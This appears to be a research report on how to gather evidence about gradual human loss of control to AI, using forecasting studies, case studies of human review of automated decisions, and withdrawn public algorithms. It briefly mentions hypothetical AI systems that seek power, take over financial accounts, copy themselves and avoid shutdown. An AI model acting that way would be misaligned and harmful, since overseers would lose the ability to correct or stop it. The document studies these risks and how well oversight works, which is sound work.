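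The table gives inferences from these arguments, assuming in each case that AI could do the work more cheaply than people.

| Observation | Against all humans losing control | Against most humans losing control |
|---|---|---|
| A few executives withdraw a profitable AI system on their own initiative | Strong | Very weak |
| A president restricts AI against the wishes of the legislature and most voters | Strong | None; it may point the other way |
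| A legislature restricts AI after a public campaign, and the law survives lobbying | Strong | Strong |
| Workers keep limits on AI that their employer would like to drop | Moderate | Strong for those workers, weaker for everyone else |
| Human-owned fortunes keep pace with the economy | Moderate, if the owners can still direct how the money is used | Weak, unless most households own a substantial share |

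Real cases are rarely this clear-cut. Executives may withdraw a system because they fear regulators, customers or their own staff, in which case more people influence the decision than the announcement suggests. To tell whether these groups had any real influence, an observer would need to know what would have happened if the executives had refused. In Cruise's case the answer is fairly clear, because the company couldn't overrule the officials who revoked its licence.

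## How much a single observation should change the estimate

A likelihood ratio measures how much an observation should change an estimate, which labels like "strong" and "weak" evidence don't. It is the probability of the observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged, a lower ratio reduces it, and a higher ratio raises it.

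The numbers in this example are invented. Someone thinks gradual loss of control is 20% likely, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Then a public agency withdraws an algorithm. This is likely on either view, because the scenarios also include people noticing early problems and fixing them. Say a withdrawal is 90% likely if the scenario is true and 97% likely if it is false. The ratio is 0.90/0.97, or about 0.93. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 0.232, which converts to a probability of 0.232/1.232, or 18.8%.

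A harder test would be whether an agency that has depended heavily on a system for ten years can hand the work back to people with little difficulty. In these scenarios, dependence makes this very difficult, so we might assume it is 10% likely if the scenario is true and 50% likely if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.10/0.50, or 0.2, and seeing it happen lowers the estimate from 20% to 4.8%. If the ten years pass and no agency manages it, the ratio is 0.90/0.50, or 1.8, and the estimate rises from 20% to 31%.

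| Observation (invented numbers) | Probability if the scenario is true | Probability if it is false | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agency withdraws an algorithm | 90% | 97% | 18.8% | 45.5% |
| An agency cheaply reverses ten years of heavy dependence | 10% | 50% | 4.8% | 31.0% |

The estimates that would follow the two possible results, weighted by the probability of each result, must average out to the starting estimate. A cheap reversal has a 42% chance of happening within the decade and would lower the estimate from 20% to 4.8%, while a decade without one would raise it to 31% (0.42 × 4.8 + 0.58 × 31 ≈ 20). So anyone who would be reassured by a cheap reversal has to become more worried if the decade passes without one. The withdrawal was less informative than its absence would have been. If no agency had ever withdrawn anything, the estimate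 would have more than doubled.

People who disagree about the scenario will also disagree about the inputs. A proponent might say that a few easy reversals are 30% likely even if the scenario is true, because the dependence that matters is elsewhere. The same event would then lower the estimate only to 13%. That argument is much more convincing from someone who makes it before the reversals happen. The other input, the probability of easy reversals if the scenario is false, is also hard to estimate. "The scenario is false" covers both a sudden AI takeover and a world where people stay comfortably in charge, and easy reversals needn't be equally likely in both.

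Real inputs would have to come from someone's judgement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, considers getting them from domain experts, skilled forecasters or language models that simulate experts. Participants thought meaningful estimates require people who know both the domain and AI development, and such people are rare.

A 20% estimate on its own also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends judging separately how strong the evidence is for and against a risk. Someone who has studied many relevant cases and someone who is guessing could both start at 20%, and the arithmetic would be the same for both.

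### Sixty withdrawals

If researchers found sixty withdrawn algorithms instead of one, multiplying the odds by the first ratio sixty times would bring the estimate down to 0.3%. This is absurd, because it would mean that sixty events the scenario's proponents expected had nearly refuted it. By the same arithmetic, 22 ordinary withdrawals would outweigh one easy reversal after ten years of dependence.

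The ratios can't simply be multiplied, because the withdrawals share causes. A court ruling can end similar systems in a dozen cities, and a newspaper investigation can prompt other agencies to check their own software. All sixty withdrawals might also come from a period when agencies still had staff who could take over the work. Multiplying is valid only if, once we know whether the scenario is true, learning of one withdrawal doesn't change the probability of another.

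The correct method is to calculate each new ratio given all the earlier withdrawals. Someone who has heard of fifty-nine will expect a sixtieth whether or not the scenario is true, so the sixtieth has a ratio close to 1. In the extreme case, a single fact explains all sixty, such as that agencies find software easy to drop while they still have people who can do the work. The sixty then count as one observation, and the estimate stays at 18.8%. If they came from five unrelated causes, each as informative as a single withdrawal, the estimate would be about 14.7%.

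How much a case should change the estimate also depends on how researchers found it. Anyone who looks for withdrawn algorithms will probably find some, so they also need to know how many agencies tried to withdraw a system and couldn't. Those failures need the same correction for dependence, because if sixty agencies were stuck with software from the same supplier, the cause might be one badly written contract.

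### Two groups that barely moved

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 22 participants considered how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Eleven were domain experts worried about AI, suggested by the project's funder and the wider effective altruism community. The other eleven were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, who have an excellent record on short-range predictions.

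The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates the most. Most of these questions were due to resolve by 2030. By the end, each group could summarize the other's arguments well, but neither had changed its estimate much. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments weren't the reason for their changes.

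One of the best questions resolving by 2030 was expected to close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or roughly 5%. The 22.7 points is the gap for the median pair of opponents, so it doesn't exactly match the difference between the final medians. The 1.2 points is an average over the possible answers, based on how participants thought they would react. The actual answer could move them more, or they could find reasons to dismiss it.

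The Forecasting Research Institute points out that if one question could resolve most of a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less already. Several questions together might resolve more of it, but the institute didn't measure how the answers were correlated, so its results can't show how much disagreement would remain in 2030.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration, and the concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without one. Near-term economic effects were not strong cruxes, but participants were judging what each indicator implied about catastrophe in general. People could lose control of an economy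 without dying out, so indicators such as labour's share of income could still matter for gradual loss-of-control scenarios.

The result closest to gradual loss of control is about when AI will displace humans as the main force deciding what happens. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. But both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether people would stay in charge after that, and questions that resolve by 2030 can barely test this.

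Another highly informative crux for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. It makes sense to learn from well-informed colleagues, but doing so also makes people's estimates depend on one another. If ten people revise their estimates because they all trust the same colleague, an outsider should count that as one revision. A journal version of the study, Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

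### Scoring a question before anyone knows the answer

In the institute's second study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better questions. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. A conditional tree is a diagram of events leading to an outcome, with branches showing how the outcome's probability changes depending on whether each event happens. Here the outcome was AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

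Interviewees first estimated the probability of that outcome. They then named events that they thought were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate, usually one for each of three successive dates. Those who supplied the most valuable questions would receive $1,000. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with detailed criteria, and eight superforecasters from the adversarial collaboration spent about a minute rating each one. A longer survey then covered thirteen questions, including two popular ones from a forecasting platform. The superforecasters were asked to spend about 20 minutes on each question, and eleven experts answered a random subset. On average, the experts put the risk of extinction at 17% and the superforecasters put it at 0.25%. The two studies shared participants, so they are not independent.

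Likelihood ratios alone are a poor guide to which questions are worth asking. As Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, note, such measures ignore how probable the event is. An event with an enormous ratio is of little use as an indicator if it will almost certainly never happen and its absence would change nothing. McCaslin and colleagues therefore used value of information, the amount by which an answer should reduce uncertainty on average:

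VOI = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

Here p is the current probability of the outcome and q is the probability of the event. The outcome's probability becomes p₁ if the event happens and p₀ if it doesn't. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty: H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It equals 1 at a probability of 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain. McCaslin and colleagues calculate the value from the size of the changes in belief, which gives the same result on average. They then divide it by H(p) to get a percentage of the maximum, where 100% means the observation would reveal the outcome with certainty.

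With the invented numbers from earlier, the easy reversal scores about 12% and the ordinary withdrawal about 1.5%. Checking for the withdrawal is informative almost entirely because of the small chance that it wouldn't happen. Once an agency has withdrawn an algorithm, asking whether any agency ever will gives no new information.

### Disempowerment and shutdown

Two of the questions are particularly relevant to human control. The first is whether "administrative disempowerment" will happen by 2030, meaning that AI systems shut many people in one country out of some important part of life. Any of five outcomes would count, such as AI systems stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election in a liberal democracy, or cutting at least 1% of the population off from much of their money for a year. The second is whether, by 2050, developers will have to try to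 disable or destroy an AI that cost over $5 million because it sought power, for example by hacking or taking over financial accounts.

| Event | Respondents | Average probability | Average change in extinction estimate if it happens | Percentage of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | Superforecasters | 16% | 13.4 times | 3.55% |
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | Experts | 37% | 1.9 times | 1.26% |
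| AI shut down for power-seeking by 2050 | Superforecasters | 38% | 2.4 times | 1.59% |
| AI shut down for power-seeking by 2050 | Experts | 54% | 1.4 times | 3.00% |

Both groups ranked administrative disempowerment first among the questions resolving by 2030. However, one superforecaster accounts for most of that group's score. This person thought the event 0.5% likely but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The other seven thought it more likely and on average wouldn't change their estimates.

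The outlier's answers are still coherent. They imply a 50% chance that such an event would come first if AI were going to cause extinction and a chance of less than half a percent if it weren't, a likelihood ratio of about 110. If 2030 passed without the event, this person's estimate should fall by half, to 0.05%, even though they had been 99.5% sure the event wouldn't happen.

The expert who suggested the question also required that the response to the event be inadequate, such as a "crappy workaround". The final version leaves out this condition, which is the most important one for gradual loss of control. Under the final version, the event would count equally whether a court restored everyone's money after 13 months or nobody ever could. It would also count if a government deliberately used AI to lock its opponents out, although that would be repression by people who were still firmly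 in control.

The shutdown question has a similar problem. If the event happened, the experts' average estimate of extinction would rise from 17% to about 24%, and if 2050 passed without it, the estimate would fall to about 10%. The experts would therefore treat the event as bad news, but critics of the gradual scenarios might cite it as proof that people can still switch AI off. Both reactions are reasonable, because the question combines the discovery that an AI sought power with its developers' response. It even counts failed attempts to disable the AI. A better test of human control would measure how often developers could remove an AI that had already misbehaved, and what they had to give up to do so.

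Commenters on the forum version of *Conditional Trees* (2024) debated whether a warning should make people more or less worried. Will Aldred was surprised that the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely with administrative disempowerment as without it, since a scare might push governments to act. Avital Morris, a co-author, replied that only four to six experts had rated each question, and that they might not expect this kind of event to provoke a useful response. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned participants had said they would lower their estimates after a series of worsening incidents that killed many people or did great damage. Many of the same people took part in both studies, so whether an incident raises or lowers the estimate may depend on the type of incident.

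The survey also included events that resemble the gradual scenarios more closely, and these scored poorly. A question about AI doing the whole job of a senior executive at top companies by 2050, or an equally striking rise in research productivity, scored 0.26% with the superforecasters and 1.12% with the experts. A question about failing institutions and declining charity scored about 0.25% with both groups. But the outcome being forecast was the death of nearly everyone, so relative disempowerment wouldn't have counted. The low scores therefore don't show that these events would be uninformative about gradual loss of control.

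The differences in average score between questions were not statistically significant. McCaslin and colleagues found that their questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting platforms. But even the best of them scored far below the 12% for the invented example of a cheap reversal. Either questions about one specific scenario can be much more informative than questions about extinction, or the invented 10% and 50% are too far apart.

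### Several warnings at once

A follow-up survey measured how much the warnings overlap. Seven superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction under each of the sixteen combinations of answers to four questions: the ones on administrative disempowerment and shutdown, whether experts would judge extinction-level pathogens feasible, and whether AI would accidentally kill over a million people without an effective response. Their average estimate would rise to 10.7 times its starting level if all four events happened and fall to about 0.3 times that level if none did.

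In the main surveys, the average increases for the four events taken separately were 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4 times. Multiplying them gives about 1,400, which would take a starting estimate of 0.25% to an impossible 350% or more. Outliers and a different method of averaging explain some of the discrepancy, but the increases also can't be multiplied as if they were independent, because the four warnings share causes and each is less alarming to someone who already knows about the others.

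Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of the seven superforecasters roughly quadrupled their starting estimates of the probability of extinction, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%, years before any of the four questions was due to resolve. Recent events or the exercise itself may have changed their minds. These changes were larger than the typical response to any single question in the study.

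### Later work

Most of the forecasts in both studies date from 2023, before current AI systems, and the participants might rate the same questions quite differently today. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast extinction, four of the most informative indicators, and how each indicator would change the risk. In the forum discussion *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the institute's chief executive said its later work on AI risk was mostly about biological and cyber threats, where superforecasters and domain experts have tended to agree more.

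Dai and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, measure actual changes in belief. They asked eight language models to propose informative questions about 293 events on Polymarket, a site where people bet on the news. They compared the market's estimate in the 24 hours before and after each question was answered. More capable models generally did better, but even the best only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times. The method doesn't rely on people to predict their own reactions, but it needs an active market and questions that resolve within about a month.

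None of these projects covers gradual loss of control. Anyone adapting them would first have to define that outcome. A population below 5,000 is easy to recognize, but people already disagree about how much control a democratic majority has today.

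## Do human vetoes over automated decisions still work?

Gradual loss-of-control scenarios predict that people will keep the right to overrule AI systems but lose the practical power to do so. Evidence that reviewers still catch the systems' mistakes would count against that prediction. Whether a reviewer can stop one automated decision is also easier to determine than how much control humanity has.

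For a veto to work, reviewers need some information about the case from outside the system they are checking, enough time to consider it, and the authority to change the outcome. They must also be able to use that authority without risking their jobs or standing. If any of these conditions is missing, the veto has little effect. For example, a clerk who has an override button but only three minutes per case can rarely do more than agree.

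### Why the override rate misleads

The catch rate, the share of wrong automated recommendations that reviewers change, shows whether they change the right ones. The override rate, the share of all automated recommendations that they change, is easy to measure but doesn't show this.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 5% of them are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 80% of the errors and mistakenly changes 1% of the correct recommendations. Another reviewer changes 5% of all recommendations at random.

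| Out of 1,000 recommendations | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations changed (out of 50) | 40 | 2.5 |
| Correct recommendations changed (out of 950) | 9.5 | 47.5 |
| Override rate | 4.95% | 5% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 19.5 | 95 |

The override rates are almost identical, yet the careful reviewer removes more than half of the errors and the random one nearly doubles them.

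Trends in the override rate are just as ambiguous. If the system improved until only 1% of its recommendations were wrong, the careful reviewer's override rate would fall to about 1.8% with no change in the catch rate. Anyone watching only the override rate might conclude that the reviewer had stopped paying attention.

A very low override rate is still informative, because reviewers can't catch more errors than the number of recommendations they change. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers change only 1% of all recommendations, they catch at most a fifth of the errors.

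### Planting known errors

Testers can measure a reviewer's catch rate only if they know which recommendations are wrong. They can plant known errors, as *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests, and correct any that get through before they do harm. They also have to track how often the reviewer changes correct recommendations, since someone who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate.

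The test needs hundreds of planted errors. If a reviewer catches 80 out of 100, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, a tester would need about 290 planted errors before the fall and another 290 after it.

Testers can plant only errors they recognize. Christiano's scenario is mostly about harm that nobody can recognize, so a high catch rate on planted errors would be weak evidence against it. Reviewers may also become more alert if they know about the test, or they may learn what planted cases look like. The test also doesn't show whether the organization acts on the reviewer's warnings.

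For some decisions the test would be unethical, such as giving child-protection staff false information about a real family to see whether they notice. The best field evidence comes from a place where staff received false information by accident.

### A software fault in Allegheny County

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced software to help staff at its child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. It uses public records to give each call a risk score from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the software labels the call a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

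For a time, a fault made some database queries return zeros, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated what the scores should have been. The study covered 11,802 referrals (groups of allegations) from January 2015 to December 2017, including 19 months before the software arrived.

Workers used the scores. After the software was introduced, they investigated about the same share of calls as before, around 45%, but more of the high-risk ones and fewer of the low-risk ones. They also noticed many of the errors. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. Social workers opened a case or provided services for more than half of the underrated calls they investigated, compared with 15% of the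 other calls they investigated. This check doesn't rely on the recalculated score.

Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the calls that the software labelled mandatory and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They therefore rejected 43% of the mistaken labels, compared with about a third of all mandatory labels. These figures are not true catch rates, because a worker may have good reasons to investigate a call with a low score.

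De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the job helped. Workers heard the call themselves, had the access and time to look up the correct records in the county's database, and had learned to make these decisions before the software existed. The researchers didn't know whether people hired later would do as well, which matters more for the gradual scenarios. Many of the errors were small, and all came from bad data. Workers who could see the right data might still miss a flaw in the model itself.

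The results are good evidence that a veto can work when all four conditions hold, but only weak evidence against gradual loss of control, since proponents of those scenarios also expect people to catch mistakes while they still have the skills.

### Reluctant clerks and police officers

In 2014 Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three groups based on 24 pieces of data, and the group determined what help they could apply for. Clerks had the final say, but according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics showed that clerks changed just under 1 in 100 results. This was mostly because they lacked time to consider the decision and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned it.

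The clerks rarely overrode the software, even though they had plenty of doubts about it. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. The clerks had the authority to override it but lacked the time and protection to act on their doubts.

Clerks may still have had more influence than the override rate suggests. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to study why clerks rarely overrode the software, which Poland later scrapped. They found that some clerks worked around it without openly correcting it. This was possible partly because clerks had to fit people's answers into fixed options. A clerk who wanted a different result could, for example, choose another of the 22 options for a person's main obstacle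 to finding work. An override rate doesn't count this resistance. This form of control is fragile, though, because it lasts only as long as the software needs a person to enter the data.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer it again. Officers answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the attacker used a weapon, and women with higher scores get more protection. Officers may overrule the score but accept it about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a report on a New York Times investigation. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit, gives the same figure and concludes that the algorithm is in effect making the decision.

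The 5% override rate alone doesn't support that conclusion, since either reviewer in the example above could have produced it. The outcomes are more worrying. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that about 8% of women with a "negligible" score and 14% with a "low" score said they had been harmed again, and that by late 2024 the system put about 85% of women at little risk. Together, these figures suggest that 7% to 12% of all the women were harmed again after receiving a negligible or low score. Even if officers had used every override to raise a score that was too low, they would have missed some of these women. But nobody could have predicted every case, and a low score for a woman with a true 10% risk is correct even if she is later attacked.

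A judicial review of 98 killings found that 55 of the victims had negligible or low VioGén risk scores. If the scores carried no information, about 83 would have. The scores are useful but miss many women, so officers' own judgement matters a great deal. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* says that few officers have training in gender-based violence and that some rely on the score blindly. Outsiders can't easily find out how many do, because Spain's interior ministry has seldom given academics access to the data, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*.

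### Judges who overrule too freely

Many American courts give judges a score for how likely a defendant is to be rearrested or miss a court date if released before trial. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) reviews studies from several jurisdictions and finds that judges often reject recommendations to release people, so they detain more people than the tools advise. Judges also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants, and that judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely.

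These studies show how often judges disagree with the software and in which direction. They can't measure how often judges catch its mistakes, because nobody learns whether a detained person would have come back to court.

A study of sentencing in Maryland, also cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, comes closer to a planted-error test. People had miscalculated some of the recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. Reviewers in Allegheny County were also better at catching errors in one direction, so a test should include errors in both directions.

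Judges have more authority than Polish clerks and less to fear from a supervisor, and they regularly overrule the software. This counts against the gradual scenarios only insofar as it shows that people can still say no, even if they use that power badly. But poor overrides also give governments a defensible reason to abolish the veto. If the software does better without the judge, people who care about fair decisions may argue for letting it decide alone, and in the gradual scenarios control passes to AI through sensible choices like this one.

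### When oversight excuses a bad system

Green thinks requiring a human reviewer can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, some require that a person have discretion over the final decision, and some require "meaningful" oversight. He found little evidence that people could do what any of these policies require. People often follow an algorithm's bad advice and reject its good advice, and training reduces this problem without eliminating it. Explanations of the algorithm's output can make people trust wrong answers more.

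He also argues that these policies legitimize systems that governments shouldn't use at all. Officials can approve an algorithm that is too inaccurate to run unsupervised by adding a human reviewer, then blame the reviewer when it fails. After a faulty facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the companies behind the system blamed its users. But the detectives had not chosen to buy the system, and the chief himself had said it was wrong 96% of the time.

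A new right to human review is very weak evidence against gradual loss of control until someone shows that reviewers catch errors. It could even be evidence for loss of control if it persuaded a legislature to accept an automated system that it would otherwise have rejected.

The best reply is that reviewers often fail because of their working conditions, which organizations can change. Much of the research on overreliance is experimental, and De-Arteaga and colleagues caution that staff may treat a hypothetical call differently from a real allegation of child abuse. *How context matters* (2025), a later study of the Polish system, argues that earlier work focused on people's cognitive limits and neglected the setting, including policy and office organization. In interviews for *From Satisficing to Artificing*, frontline officials most often described combining the tool with their own judgement.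 Some ignored it, and few simply deferred to it. But officials may not notice when they are deferring, so interviews probably understate how often it happens.

Green accepts part of this reply. He acknowledges the Allegheny result, leaves open how good oversight could become, and notes that people sometimes do better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's answer. He would keep the reviewers but require agencies to show that their form of oversight works and to get public approval before using an algorithm. A planted-error test could supply some of that evidence, but it wouldn't address his objection that some systems, such as facial recognition used for mass surveillance, are unjust even when accurate.

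### People supervising AI agents

The public systems above produce a score and leave the next step to a person. AI agents carry out long sequences of actions, such as editing files and running commands, so their supervisors have to decide how often to check what the agents are doing.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions, including many with its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent asks for permission before each action. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article about the research, reports that users approve 93% of these requests. That rate means little on its own, because most of the requests may be harmless. The article also reports that new users let the agent approve all its own actions about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by their 750th session.

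Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at a rate of around 9% compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki. Experienced users seem to have stopped checking each step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect human control to work roughly like this, so approving fewer individual actions isn't necessarily a loss of control.

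But like the override rate, the interruption rate doesn't show how many harmful actions users missed. It also doesn't show whether users interrupted to prevent a mistake or to add a detail. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more confident from the start. Anthropic notes that some of the rise in automatic approval may reflect users changing a default setting they never liked.

Code review shows more clearly what happens when AI produces more work than people can check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally check before it is added. By the end of the study, the company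 attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

| Code review at the company | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing them, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

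The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. People were still doing at least as much careful reviewing as before, but it covered a shrinking share of the work. In early 2025, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review.

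People can only catch errors in code they read, so these figures limit the share of errors they could have caught. If errors were spread evenly, that limit was 89% before and 68% by the end. It would be higher if the company sent its riskiest changes to people.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that both measures miss many defects. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to completion, so people weren't just approving them automatically. However, the data come from one company that was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on AI spending, and nobody planted errors to test reviewers.

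Developers also report in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) that larger and more numerous changes lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI reviewers were no less likely to have trouble keeping up. The software company StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review the code.

The four conditions may not be enough when people would rather not decide. *Who's in Charge?* describes users who asked Claude for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and appeared to send them nearly word for word. They knew their own situation better than Claude did, had time to think, and could have ignored the advice without penalty. Some later regretted such messages, saying things like "it wasn't me". Only 0.018% of conversations showed signs that a user had acted against their own values in this way, but the researchers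 consider this a lower bound because people who regret a message may not return to say so.

Conversations about software development had some of the lowest rates of concern in the study, below 1%, compared with about 8% for relationships and lifestyle. But the study didn't measure skipped checks, so developers who approved changes without reading them would barely affect these rates.

### What trend would count against the scenarios

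None of these studies measured a catch rate at two points in time, so they can't show whether human vetoes are getting weaker. Repeating planted-error tests over several years while AI takes over more of the work would provide useful evidence.

| Trend as AI does more of the work | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Override rate falls, catch rate holds steady | Counts against the scenarios: the system has improved and people can still correct it |
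| Override rate holds steady, catch rate falls | Fits the scenarios: people still intervene, but in the wrong places |
| Both fall, and few errors get through | Fits relative disempowerment: the results are good, but people contribute less to them |
| People review fewer decisions but catch as many of the serious errors | Counts against the scenarios, if people also choose which decisions to review |

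The strongest evidence would be that reviewers caught the same share of serious errors, or a larger one, while each reviewer's workload at least doubled. This would also have to be true of reviewers who had never done the job without AI, and the organization would have to act on the errors they found. It would be less reassuring if the share fell whenever volume rose and recovered only when the company hired more reviewers, because competitors could save money by not making those hires.

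A steady catch rate doesn't guarantee a steady level of harm. At the software company's rate of growth, reviewers who kept catching 80% of errors would miss 3.1 times as many as before. The number of missed errors would stay constant if reviewers caught about 94%, or if the AI made about two thirds fewer mistakes per change. Automated reviewers could also keep the number down, but then the human catch rate might fall towards zero without anyone noticing a problem.

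Allegheny County would be a good place to start. Its workers caught many errors in 2016 and 2017, when all of them had learned the job without a score. Researchers could repeat the comparison with workers hired since then, using training cases instead of real families, to see whether people who have always had the software can also catch errors.

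## What withdrawn public systems show about reversal

A reversal removes an automated system, whereas overruling one of its decisions leaves it in place. In the gradual scenarios, removal eventually becomes too difficult. Governments have already withdrawn many automated systems, but the withdrawals took anywhere from days to years.

### Exam grades in England

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of COVID-19. Teachers estimated the grade each student would have achieved, and Ofqual, the exams regulator, designed a statistical model to make the grades comparable between schools. The model could give more weight to a school's past results in a subject than to its teachers' estimates. It also ignored whether a school's results had been improving, because Ofqual thought allowing for trends risked being unfair. A very good student at a school that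 rarely got top grades could therefore be given a lower grade.

A-level results, which decide most university places, came out on 13 August 2020. Nearly 40% of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Students noticed at once, because they knew what they had expected and many had just lost a university place. They protested in the streets, and on 17 August the government backed down. Each student then received the higher of the teacher's estimate and the calculated grade, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

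The reversal took four days mainly because the exam boards already had a replacement on file, the teachers' estimates, so nobody had to mark or build anything. The main drawback was grade inflation, since grades could go up but not down, and universities had to find room for more students than they had planned for. When the government cancelled exams again in 2021, teachers decided the grades, and exams returned in 2022.

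Many people accused the model of penalizing students from poorer families. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that the model's adjustments were similar across socio-economic groups and, at the top grades, larger for better-off students. These averages don't show whether the model was fair to a strong student at a weak school. But the case suggests that protest can stop a system before anyone has worked out exactly what is wrong with it.

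### Fraud profiling in the Netherlands

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, was a Dutch government tool for finding people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labour law. Public bodies pooled data such as work, tax, housing and property records. The software used this data to pick out people and companies to investigate, but it didn't stop anyone's benefits by itself.

Agencies rarely used SyRI, although it had a legal basis from 2014. The Hague District Court (2020) lists five projects begun since 2015, of which only two went ahead, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020). Far more people had their data searched than the software flagged. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Inzet SyRI in Bloemhof en Hillesluis* (2018) announced that the city would link data on every household in two districts. The mayor stopped that trial in the summer of 2019,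 according to DutchNews.nl's *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020).

Another SyRI project ran in the town of Capelle aan den IJssel. Its results appear in *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg (GroenLinks) aan de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken* (Buitenweg and Van Ark, 2019), a published exchange between a member of parliament and the state secretary for social affairs. SyRI flagged 137 people at 41 addresses, but investigators used none of the reports, partly because data errors had spoiled the matching. The ministry received the project's evaluation in March 2018 and published it in June 2019. The state secretary blamed staff changes for much of the delay.

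Officials didn't notify the people SyRI flagged, though people could ask whether they were on the register. Organizations therefore had to object on their behalf. In March 2018 two writers and a coalition of civil-liberties and clients' groups sued the state, and a trade union federation later joined them. On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life, because nobody could adequately see or check how the government used the system.

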